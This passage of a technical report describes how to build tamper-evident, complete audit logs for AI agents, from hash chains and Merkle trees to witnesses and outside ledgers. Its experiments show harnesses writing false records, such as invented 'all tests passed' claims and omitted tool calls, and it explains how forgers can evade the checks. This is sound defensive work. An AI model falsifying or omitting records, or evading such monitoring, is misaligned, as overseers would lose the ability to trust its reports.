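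Clock drift can make a permitted action look like misconduct. Suppose the harness dates an email 10:00:00 and the authorisation server dates its approval 10:00:40. Either the agent sent the email without approval or the harness's clock is slow. The collector should record when it receives each event and keep the original timestamp too. If events from one machine usually arrive a second after their stated time and the gap grows to a minute, either the clock has drifted or the connection has slowed. An event that arrives before its stated time almost certainly comes from a machine whose clock is fast.

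A developer who controls the collector can switch it off. Each source should therefore send a test event every minute, and the monitoring account should raise an alarm when three in a row fail to arrive. The alarm has to run there because a collector that has stopped can't raise it.

A test event will not reveal a change that affects only other events. A collector can filter, transform and reroute data before passing it on, according to the gateway vendor Kong's product documentation, *Gen AI OpenTelemetry spans attributes reference*, so one new rule could discard everything from a single agent. The security team should approve each change and regularly record the settings in force. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of safety filters that silently loaded only some of its rules, so its name and version number did not accurately describe what was running.

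### Partial readings and declared scope

A record can be genuine, unaltered and still incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example from Certisyn, a company that keeps a register of 3,413 public web addresses and checks whether their contents change. Certisyn had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the response. In 74 of those cases, the response was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most its instrument would read. In the other eight, the instrument cut off compressed data at the same limit, and the data then expanded past it.

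Length is also a poor check on whether content has changed. Of 298 pages that changed between readings, 294 had the same number of bytes as before.

Certisyn reported these figures about its own system, and it has a commercial interest in the problem. Certisyn (2026) has claimed ownership of some of the subject matter in a draft internet standard for attesting coverage. Even so, 74 responses of exactly the maximum length are hard to explain unless the instrument cut most of them short.

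The example firm would create the same problem if it cut off every event at 4 KB. An agent's command could print several pages of harmless test results followed by a list of customer passwords, and the store would keep only the test results. The firm can check for this by plotting the lengths of its stored events, since a cut-off produces a spike at one length.

Ghanem and Al-Bander require each record to include a declared scope, which specifies whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the observer excluded and why. An entry at the example firm might read: "Incomplete: 4,096 of 61,250 bytes. Population: all tool calls through the model gateway on 3 November. Excluded: 212 calls from a test server." If a record has no declared scope, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed. The declared scope can also be wrong, so the auditor should recompute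 some of the exclusions from the stated population.

### The power to stop an agent

A read-only monitor cannot stop an agent. If the security team takes ten minutes to respond to an alert, an agent that makes a call every five seconds will make 120 more calls before anyone responds. A monitor with the power to stop agents could act faster, but it would hold credentials for the systems it watches, and an error or an intruder in the monitor could affect all of them.

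The firm can put the power to suspend an agent's credentials in a small separate program that reads serious alerts from the queue and does nothing else. The program can't restart an agent, edit code or read prompts, and staff can use it as well. This creates a path from the monitor to the agents, but it carries only one instruction. Someone could still halt the firm's work by planting misleading telemetry. The firm might therefore require a person to confirm any automatic stop after the first ten in an hour, although this would slow the response if many agents misbehaved at once.

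Irreversible actions still need a person's approval beforehand, and the authorisation server should enforce this even when the monitor is down.

### Who may read the telemetry

The central store will soon contain much of the firm's source code, along with customer data and questions that engineers would not want their managers to see. An intruder would probably learn more from it than from any single agent's machine. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts, outputs, tool arguments and tool results may be sensitive. For live systems where this is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the telemetry.

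The example firm can split its store in two. An index would hold the agent, engineer, time, tool, size and hash for each event, which at 500 bytes per event comes to about 183 GB a year. A second store would hold the full text. The monitor reads both, but a member of the security team can open the text only for a numbered case and with a colleague's approval. The system records every reading in a log that the readers can't edit. Internal audit reviews the log, so someone who opened 3,000 prompts to investigate one deleted file would have to explain why. If the monitor is a model hosted by another vendor, the firm is also sending its code to a second company, and the contract should limit how long that company keeps it.

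Deciding how long to keep the text is harder. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that stronger evidence requires keeping more data for longer, and suggest limiting tamper-evident storage to records that a conclusion will depend on. But nobody knows in November which of the day's million calls an investigator will need in March. The firm could keep the index for several years, along with the text of dangerous actions such as changes to the live customer database, and delete the rest of the text after six months. After the deletion, an investigator could still show that an agent ran a command at a certain time, and could use the hash to check whether a copy of the command was genuine. Without a copy, the command's wording would probably be lost.

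## Building a tamper-evident evidence log

Administrators of the example firm's central store can change its permissions, so an auditor who doubts those administrators needs a log in which any change would show. No record can stay unchangeable for ever, although storage vendors often sell such logs as "immutable". A storage lock can block deletion only until it expires or the disks fail. Cryptography can reveal a change but can't prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

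Cryptographic methods also weaken over time. Schneier and Kelsey named SHA-1 as a suitable hash function, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A firm that keeps records for decades must therefore rehash old records with a newer function, and give the new hashes to outsiders, before the old function is broken.

### The hash chain

A hash chain ties each entry to all the entries before it. For entry e_i, the log stores the hash

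h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which always produces 32 bytes, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier hash. Anyone can verify the chain by recomputing every hash. If someone edits entry 500 and leaves the rest alone, the recomputed h_500 no longer matches the stored one.

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested an open-source library of this kind by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries in 2,000 random trials, and verification caught every change. As Nakrani acknowledges, this mainly confirms that the code works, because the design guarantees the result.

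A plain hash chain is weakest at its end. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain revealed the changes at nine positions but not at the last entry, because no later hash depended on that entry.

The bigger problem is that computing a hash requires no secret. Suppose an engineer at the example firm controls every copy of a four-entry log and wants to hide that an agent deleted a table. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters:

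| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Forged text | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens ticket 311 | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent connects to the customer database | b204 | Unchanged | b204 |
| 3 | Agent deletes the customer table | 5fa9 | Agent reads the customer table | d83c |
| 4 | Agent closes ticket 311 | 91e6 | Unchanged | 0a57 |

The engineer changes entry 3 and recomputes two hashes. The forged log then passes verification, and nothing inside it distinguishes it from a genuine one. At the speeds Nakrani measured, recomputing the hashes for a day's million entries would take less than a minute. But if someone outside the firm had kept the value 91e6, comparing it with the forged log would expose the change. Nakrani concedes that AuditWeave does not stop a person who controls the storage from rewriting the log this way, and leaves outside copies of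 the hash to future work.

### Signatures and erased keys

A digital signature restricts who can write a valid entry. The collector signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The protection fails if a storage administrator also holds the private key or an intruder steals it.

The auditor must also get the public key from somewhere other than the log, because a forger could replace both a signature and the key stored beside it. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype whose verifier never accepts a key merely because it is stored beside a signature.

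Schneier and Kelsey's method protects old entries even after an intruder takes over the logging machine:

1. Before the log starts, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret key, A_0.
2. For each entry, the logging machine computes the chain hash h_i and a tag, z_i = MAC(A_i, h_i). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key.
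3. The logging machine computes the next key, A_{i+1} = H(A_i), and erases A_i.
4. The trusted machine, which still has A_0, can regenerate every key and check every tag.

An intruder who arrives after entry 5,000 finds only the next key. The intruder can't run the hash function backwards to compute the earlier keys, and so can't forge tags for the earlier entries. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The intruder can still delete those entries, but the trusted machine will notice at its next check. Bellare and Yee (2001) studied forward security for methods that rely on a shared secret in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, with audit logs as one application.

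The method cannot protect entries written after the takeover, because the compromised machine then records whatever the intruder wants. It also lets the trusted machine forge entries, since that machine holds every key. Holt and Seamons (2005), in *Logcrypt*, used public-key methods to separate creating a log from verifying it. Internal audit at the example firm could then check the tags without being able to produce them.

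Schneier and Kelsey note that the problem disappears when the logging machine always has a reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it can send each entry immediately. The example firm's sources already do this. Erasing keys would mainly protect events waiting in a source's disk buffer during an outage, when an agent on the same machine might be able to edit them.

### Merkle trees

To check one old entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs every entry between it and a trusted hash. A Merkle tree makes this check much less work. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapts the Merkle tree for logs that keep growing.

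The log's software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains, called the root:

- entry: H(0 ‖ e)
- pair: H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The 0 and 1 prevent a forger from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Changing any entry changes the root.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry belongs under a given root. It consists of the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so the proof for any one of the firm's million daily tool calls needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with the 20 hashes in order, and compares the final hash with the root. If a customer asks to see the approval for one email, the firm can send that entry and its proof without revealing the other 999,999 entries.

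Crosby and Wallach used about 3 KB of data to prove that a random event was present in a log of 80 million events, whereas a hash chain would have needed 800 MB.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose an auditor holds the root of a log with three entries, and the log has since grown to seven. The firm sends five hashes, covering entries 1–2, 3, 4, 5–6 and 7. The auditor combines the hashes for entries 1 to 3, which should give the old root, and then combines all five, which should give the new one. If both match, entries 1 to 3 cannot have changed, because the same hashes for them went into both calculations. The proof stays small as the log grows. A year of the firm's log, 365 million entries, fits in 29 levels, and Crosby and Wallach's method needs at most two hashes per level, so the whole proof takes at most 1,856 bytes.

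The signature should cover the number of entries as well as the root. Beshane's software fills an incomplete level of the hash tree by repeating the level's last hash, as several designs do. A log of three entries therefore has the same root as a log of four in which the last entry appears twice, and the signed count distinguishes them.

The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates identifying websites. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a similar system that signs and timestamps the record of a complete agent session and adds it to a Merkle log. It presents this as a new combination of established cryptographic methods, which is reassuring because a firm should be wary of new cryptography in an evidence log.

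A tamper-evident log works only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach stress that if a log's owner knows nobody will check a particular root, the owner can alter the entries under it without being caught. Auditors don't need to check every root, but the owner must be unable to predict which ones they will check.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

A checkpoint is a short signed summary of the log at one moment, with the log's name, the number of entries and the root. A witness is an outside party that holds checkpoints, so that the log's owner cannot rewrite history unnoticed. The exchange between them is simple:

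1. The firm signs a new checkpoint and sends it to the witness, with a consistency proof from the previous one.
2. The witness checks the signature, and checks the proof against the checkpoint it already holds.
3. If both are correct, the witness adds its own signature, called a cosignature, and stores the checkpoint. If not, it refuses and alerts the auditor.
4. The firm keeps the cosignatures with the log.

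The witness never sees a tool call, so the firm reveals little beyond how busy its agents are.

Without witnesses, an owner can keep two versions of a log and show them to different people. An insurer might see a version in which an engineer approved a deletion, while a customer sees one in which the agent acted alone. Each version is internally consistent. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree revealed such a split at any of ten positions, but comparing the two versions with roots stored outside the system revealed all ten.

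The specification *tlog cosignature* deals with this by having readers check for a quorum, a minimum number of cosignatures, before they trust an inclusion proof. If readers require k cosignatures from n witnesses, two conflicting logs can both reach the quorum only if at least 2k − n witnesses sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. With three witnesses and a quorum of two, one corrupt witness is enough for a split. With five witnesses and a quorum of four, it takes three, and the log can still operate when one witness is offline.

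The firm's auditor, its insurer and a large customer would be natural witnesses, because they have different interests and none of them works for the firm. A firm that can't find enough willing outsiders could use a public log such as Sigsum, which has witness cosigning built in.

The owner can still rewrite entries made since the last witnessed checkpoint. Replacing hourly checkpoints with one every minute reduces the number of the firm's tool calls at risk from about 42,000 to about 700, and the extra traffic is trivial.

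Schneier and Kelsey suggest a cheaper measure that works inside one organisation. Separate machines periodically record each other's latest chain hash in their own logs, so nobody can change one log unnoticed without changing the others too. The firm's model gateway and authorisation server could do this, because IT runs one and security runs the other. The measure would not convince an outsider who suspects the whole company.

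### Trusted timestamps

A timestamping authority prevents backdating. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, the firm sends the authority a hash of a record, and the authority returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. An engineer who fabricates an approval on Thursday therefore cannot get a timestamp showing that it existed on Monday.

*Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents' actions, timestamps its checkpoints in this way. It proposes using "qualified" providers because the European Union's eIDAS regulation presumes that a checkpoint they timestamp is intact, so anyone who disputes it must argue against that presumption. According to *Mandato*, an auditor can also verify that the log is complete, but this check can cover only events that reached the log.

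A timestamping authority does not check whether each checkpoint is consistent with the last, so the firm could obtain timestamps for two conflicting logs and later produce whichever suited it. Timestamps therefore supplement witnesses but do not replace them.

### Write-once storage

Write-once storage prevents administrators from deleting or overwriting entries. Schneier and Kelsey mention an early example in which Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the record. Cloud providers now offer retention locks, which do the same in software. The strictest versions stop even the customer's administrators from deleting a file before its retention period ends.

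These locks still depend on the provider, and closing the whole account may destroy files that nobody could delete individually. The firm should keep a second copy with another provider, under an account that the IT department cannot close. A lock also preserves any false entries in the log.

Merkle logs suit write-once storage because the hash of a completed part of the tree never changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audit. That seems right if the board's main worry is a dishonest employee, but such a chain would give less assurance to a customer who distrusts the firm itself.

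### Records from attested hardware

An administrator who can't alter the log might replace the program that writes it. Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which the operating system and the cloud provider's software cannot read or change. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains how an outsider can check what is running there:

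1. The outsider sends a fresh random number.
2. The processor measures the program by hashing its initial code and settings.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The outsider checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the approved program, and confirms that the random number is the one just sent. A match on the number shows that nobody has replayed an old report.

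Bicakci applies tamper-evident logging to grant applications. Each evaluation produces a signed record that links the original application, the cleaned-up text the model received, the versions of the model and scoring rules, and the result. The record can show that nobody swapped the model or changed the score, but not that the score was fair.

The example firm could run its collector in a trusted execution environment. An auditor would then know that the approved collector wrote the log, but the collector would still sign a false event if the harness sent one. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) say that logging systems that need specialised hardware are impractical in ordinary and cloud settings. That objection is weaker for trusted execution environments, since Bicakci cites a Microsoft cloud service that already runs language models in one. The firm would still have to trust the chip's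 manufacturer and learn to manage the measurements, and witnesses would probably bring it more benefit for less effort.

### What the protection costs

Recent prototypes add very little time to each event. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, used records of fixed size, each with its own signature, and needed 28.4 microseconds (millionths of a second) per event. The table compares this with other published measurements:

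| System | What it does for each event | Time per event | Time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | Hash chain | 22.4 µs | 0.24 µs |
| Kao's prototype | Fixed-size signed record | 28.4 µs | Not reported |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Hash chain, Merkle tree and blockchain anchor | 47.6 µs | 20.3 µs |
| Beshane's prototype, before the record is safely on disk | Policy check, numbered record and signed receipt | 141.9 µs | 0.94 µs (policy check only) |
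| Crosby and Wallach's prototype, 2009 | Merkle tree with signatures | About 571 µs | Not reported |

The researchers used different machines and mostly artificial workloads, so the table is not a basis for ranking the systems. It does show that processing time is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected. Even at 571 microseconds per event, protecting a million events a day would take less than ten minutes.

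Of the 48 microseconds that Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system adds, about 27 came from the protection, since their measurements show that plain logging took 20. The median also doesn't reflect occasional pauses. One event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and prepared a blockchain transaction.

Their records take 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 bytes for plain logging. For the example firm, that is 512 MB a day, or 187 GB a year, in addition to the 4 GB of full events each day.

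Checking is cheap too. AuditWeave verified 100,000 entries in 1.21 seconds, so a full check of the firm's day would take about 12 seconds.

### When a record counts as stored

Suppose an agent asks to email a customer. The harness sends a record to the log, receives a reply and lets the agent send the email. If the machine then loses power while the log is still holding the record in memory, the record is lost even though the email was sent, and hashes and signatures can't recover it.

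Beshane measured how much closing this gap slows the prototype. In buffered mode, it hands the record to the operating system and replies immediately. The median response time was 141.9 microseconds, and throughput was about 27,000 requests a second. In synchronised mode, it waits to reply until the operating system reports that the record is on the disk. The median response time rose to 16 milliseconds, about 113 times as long, and throughput fell to about 242 requests a second.

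Adding worker threads lengthened the wait without raising throughput, because the prototype writes one record at a time to keep records in order. With one, four and eight threads, the wait was about 4, 16 and 32 milliseconds, while throughput stayed near 243 a second.

A limit of 242 records a second is about 20 times the example firm's average rate, which is enough on an ordinary day. If 1,000 agents made a call at the same moment, the last would wait about four seconds. The firm could shorten that wait by saving several records with one disk operation, a common technique in databases.

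Each reply in Beshane's design is a signed receipt showing whether the record was safely on disk. A program can refuse to act without a receipt confirming that it was. If the authorisation server keeps the receipt and the log's owner later removes the record, the receipt proves that the record once existed. An agent's harness is a poor place to keep receipts, since the harness may itself be under investigation.

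A disk can also fail, and an administrator can wipe it. How far a record must travel before the agent may act should therefore depend on the action:

- For reading a file, a buffered record is enough.
- For editing code, the record should be on a local disk, because someone may need to trace and reverse the edit.
- For an irreversible action, such as sending an email, the record should also have reached the separate monitoring account.

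The firm should record the agent's intention before an irreversible action and the result afterwards. If a crash occurs between the two, the log will contain an intention without a result, and an investigator will know which action to check.

An evidence log also needs rules for handling failures. If a write fails, Beshane's prototype stops instead of continuing with a gap in the numbering. If the harness repeats a request because the reply was lost, the prototype returns the original receipt without writing a second record. After a crash, it discards an unfinished last record but will not open a log with damage anywhere else. Reopening and reading 100,000 records took just under a second.

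Beshane's earlier paper on the same system described background logging and reported performance that Beshane admits the released prototype did not reproduce. Buyers of logging products should ask whether the advertised speed was measured before or after the records reached the disk.

### Keeping and deleting the records

The example firm needs a written procedure before it locks anything, because an administrator can usually lengthen a strict retention lock but not shorten it.

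1. **Set the period for each kind of record.** The firm has already chosen its periods for the index and the text, but any legal minimum comes first.
2. **Separate the people who hold keys from the people who run the storage.** The example firm's division between IT and the security team already does this. When the security team replaces a signing key, it must keep the old public key for as long as any record depends on it.
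3. **Allow legal holds.** A hold suspends deletion of records that may matter in a dispute. The company's lawyer should place it, naming the case and the records, and a second person should agree before it ends. The hold must also cover decryption keys and backups, since an encrypted record is useless without its key.
4. **Test restoration.** Every quarter, someone outside IT picks a day at random, restores it to a clean machine, decrypts a few records and recomputes the root. The root should match the checkpoint that the witnesses hold for that day.
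5. **Delete on schedule and keep the hashes.** The tree remains verifiable after the entries have gone.

The restoration test should also check the log against the most recent checkpoint. If an administrator replaces the log with last week's backup, every hash and signature in it will still be correct. Beshane's prototype does not defend against this, but a witness that holds yesterday's checkpoint would reveal the missing entries.

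Crosby and Wallach describe a way to prove that nobody deleted entries too early. Each entry carries a label, and each branch of the tree carries a hash-protected summary of the labels below it. The firm could label every entry with its expiry date and every branch with the latest date beneath it. An auditor who finds a branch missing can then check its date to see whether everything in it had expired.

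### Erasing personal data

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. An append-only log makes this difficult, because removing a name from an old entry would change the entry's hash.

One solution is to keep personal data in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. Beshane warns that a hash does not hide data that someone could guess. An employee with a list of customers could hash every email address on it and look for a match in the log. The firm should therefore add a long random value to each item before hashing it, and delete that value together with the data.

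The alternative is to encrypt each record and destroy its key when the record must be deleted. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a key for its whole batch. They note that deleting an event's key achieves nothing while the batch key survives, because anyone who holds the batch key can derive the event's key again. Destroying the batch key has the same problem, since their batch keys are all derived from a single master secret. It would also make every other event in the batch unreadable.

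A separate random key for each event avoids both problems. At 32 bytes each, a million keys a day take up 32 MB. The firm must keep them in a store that permits deletion and must remove a destroyed key from its backups too. Destroying a key may not count as erasure in law. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details still identify someone. The engineer's name would remain in the example firm's index, beside the unreadable text.

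### Choosing the mechanisms

| Mechanism | Attacker it defeats | Who must still be trusted | Cost for the example firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree | Someone who edits old entries but can't rewrite the rest | Whoever controls the store | Seconds or minutes of computing a day |
| Signatures | A storage administrator without the signing key | The holder of the key | Little computing; careful handling of keys |
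| Erased keys | An intruder who arrives after the entry | The holder of the first key, unless the method uses public keys | A second, trusted machine |
| Trusted timestamps | Someone who backdates a record | The timestamping authority | One request per checkpoint |
| Witnesses | An owner who rewrites the log or shows two versions | Enough of the witnesses | A few hundred bytes per checkpoint; agreements with outsiders |
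| Write-once storage | An administrator who deletes records | The storage provider | Storage for the whole period, including for mistakes |
| Attested hardware | An administrator who replaces the logging program | The chip's manufacturer and whoever approves the program | Suitable machines and specialist staff |
| Public blockchain | An owner who rewrites the log, even if nobody chose witnesses beforehand | The blockchain's continued operation | About $20 a year for hourly checkpoints on a cheap network |

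The example firm could reasonably start with a signed Merkle tree, a storage lock and five witnesses, then add timestamps if it expects to use the log in court.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for storing checkpoints on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Using assumed fees, they estimate that 1,000 checkpoints would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those rates, hourly checkpoints would cost the firm about $60,000 a year on Ethereum or $20 a year on the cheaper network.

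They also report that, of the versions they tested, only the blockchain one let a neutral third party verify the record. However, every other version kept its hashes inside the system, and they did not test witnesses or timestamps. The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping a copy outside the system, but gives no evidence that the copy has to be on a blockchain.

Even with a blockchain, the person checking the log must learn from another source which blockchain account belongs to the firm. The firm must still store the records and hand them over, because the blockchain holds only a hash.

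The firm does not need a public blockchain if everyone who may later rely on the log can agree in advance on a few independent witnesses. The firm, its insurer and its customers could name these witnesses in their existing contracts. A blockchain is more useful when the companies involved have never agreed on whom to trust, for example when one company's agent passes a task to another company's agent and the task causes damage.

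## Checking that the record is complete

If a coding agent at the example firm deletes a customer table and the harness never records the command, the Merkle tree, the storage lock and the five witnesses will protect a log that omits the deletion. They protect integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries, but not completeness, meaning that no event is missing. They also can't ensure that an entry is true, because a hash chain protects a false entry in the same way as a true one.

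### Valid seals on false records

Dai and colleagues gave aider, a coding harness, a hash chain over its own log and altered the program so that it wrote false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a claim the model had never made, that every test passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because the harness computed each hash from whatever it had written.

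Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. In the 28 SWE-agent runs mentioned earlier, 19 of which had gaps, the saved records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. SWE-agent had rejected 21 because the model sent several at once, and 14 because they contained an argument it did not accept. The other two remain unexplained. The rejected calls never ran, so leaving them out hid no damage, but it would have misled an investigator who wanted to know what the model had tried to do. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 from SWE-agent and two from aider.

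They also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's codex and Google's gemini-cli, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. None kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only an append-only log that the program itself writes. An AI model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor also found no such record. It agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the other, where the first model had given none. People did not recheck this finding, and the audit excluded closed-source products. A firm that uses one of these frameworks can still add an outside record.

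### How well readers notice alterations

Dai and colleagues tested whether three AI models and a panel of volunteers could tell if a record had been altered. They copied 115 records and, in each copy, removed an entry, changed one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one) or added one for an event that never happened. Each model and volunteer judged one copy at a time.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered copies flagged |
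|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but wrongly flagged 2 in 5 genuine records. If someone had altered 1 in 100 records at the example firm, about 1 in 50 of Gemini's alarms would be correct, and fewer than 1 in 10 of Claude's.

These results apply to careful tampering. The researchers refined their alterations until a Claude model that saw both copies side by side could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. The volunteers were the researchers' acquaintances, and professional investigators might do better.

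The models had particular trouble detecting omissions. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful and 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply. DeepSeek called the honest records unfaithful more often than the incomplete ones. Claude did better with the invented claim about passing tests, which it flagged in all 14 records. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those 14, but it also flagged 11 of the 14 honest records. When the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the run, however, it quoted the invented claim as the agent's report every time. An investigator who asks a model to summarise a log therefore cannot rely on it to warn that part of the log is false.

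The records were still useful for other purposes. The three models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74 to 91 per cent of runs when they had the records, compared with at most 17 per cent when they had only the final code. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on anything besides the agent's own words. A correct and confident answer about a run is therefore weak evidence that the run's record is sound.

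### A second writer and a two-way comparison

A second writer gives the reader something to compare the harness's record with.

Dai and colleagues kept their outside record, which they call a ledger, at two points that a harness can't avoid: its traffic with the model, and the programs and files on its machine. A script then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions:

- The omission check takes each item in the ledger and looks for it in the harness's record.
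- The fabrication check takes each item in the harness's record and looks for it in the ledger. An item with no match is either invented or altered.

For an invented run at the example firm, the comparison might look like this:

| Outside ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks to run the tests | Model asks to run the tests | Match |
| Tests report three failures | Tests report no failures | Altered entry, which both checks report |
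| Model asks to delete the backup folder | No entry | Omission |
| No entry | Model reports that an engineer agreed | Fabrication |

Each harness needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code to split its record into items, and most need a few exemptions. For example, aider sometimes writes an error message that looks like a reply from the model, although the model never sent it. The rest of the mechanism takes about 230 lines.

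| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Aider altered to write false records | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Five harnesses, with some exemptions added after the researchers read the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses, with every rule fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

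The test on three harnesses is the most convincing, because the researchers could not fit the rules to the results. The omission check also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but SWE-agent had dropped a call in each of them. To test whether the fabrication check was too lenient, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged every one. The result for the two later harnesses is slightly less convincing, because the script chosen in advance found only three of eight omissions in one format. The researchers counted all eight after correcting how the script read the files.

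Exemptions greatly affect the number of false alarms. In the test on five harnesses, the fabrication check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records under the exemptions named beforehand, and one after the researchers added more. If the example firm's million calls come from 5,000 runs a day, those rates would produce about 1,600 false alarms a day with the original exemptions and 43 with the added ones. But any exemption can also hide a falsified record. In one of the later tests, the check detected a failed test rewritten as a pass, but an exemption for shortened outputs cancelled the alarm. The security team should therefore approve each exemption, and engineers should not be able to add their own.

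Dai and colleagues conclude that adding a second writer, not a better reader, turns a record into evidence. Their results support the claim about the second writer well. However, they did not ask the AI models to look for alterations using the ledger, so the experiment does not show how well a reader with both records would do.

### What the comparison misses

One of the two alterations missed in the test on three harnesses changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so it does not appear in the model traffic. The exit code would show that the test had failed, but the ledger has no other copy of the text. This gap is awkward because people often rely on the last test result. The example firm could run the final tests again on a machine that the agents can't reach.

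A forger can also reuse genuine text. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the matching rules and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new wording failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. For example, a harness could copy the message "all tests passed" from before a faulty change and insert it afterwards. The researchers then changed the rule so that most ledger items could be matched only once. In the second round, this caught all 50 attempts but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

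The comparison skips items shorter than 20 characters, so it would skip `rm -rf backups`, a 14-character command that deletes a folder. If the harness left this command out of its record, the check would not report the omission, though the ledger's list of programs would still contain the command. The example firm should give each tool call a number at the gateway and match calls by number as well as by text.

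### Auditable claims

A customer who asks whether a person approves the agents' actions needs more than a list of differences between two logs. According to Zhao, a claim about an agent is auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period covered
- the records required, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
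- the rule for deciding the verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test. Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that any covered action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every covered action and each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

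Setting the rule beforehand matters because each side may want to change it later. For example, a manager who finds an unapproved email might argue that a general approval given last month should count.

### Four emails and three log entries

Zhao's email example narrows the claim "a person approves every external email" to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. A person must have approved each one before it was sent, and the approval must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent logs its own actions, the authorisation server logs approvals and the mail gateway logs deliveries.

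One email clearly had approval. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later to the same recipient with the same attachment. For the email described earlier, the agent logged a confirmation but the server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for all of March. A storage migration lost the server's log for the hour relevant to a third email. That email is undecidable, because a missing record does not prove that nobody approved it.

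Zhao then compares the gateway's log with the agent's. The gateway's log lists four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three, although all its signatures and hashes are valid. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no approval for the fourth email, so it contradicts the claim if the agent sent it. The claim doesn't cover emails sent by a person. The verdict on that email is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it.

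Even if the totals had been equal, the auditor would still have to match each email by recipient and attachment, because a log with one email missing and a false one added would also contain four entries.

*Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework that Zhao extends, measures the fraction of relevant actions that a record contains. If the agent sent all four emails, its log would score 75 per cent. The framework also describes a record that contains an approved email but omits an earlier attempt that a policy check had blocked. A mail gateway would not reveal the missing attempt, because the blocked email never reached it, so the component that blocked the email has to keep its own record.

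### Why a party's own log is not enough

Zhao proves that an auditor who reads only a party's own log can never properly find that every action complied. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month:

1. In history A, the agent sends two emails, both with approval, and logs both.
2. In history B, the agent sends the same two emails and a third without approval, which it leaves out of the log.
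3. The log is identical in both histories, and so are its hashes, signatures and checkpoints.
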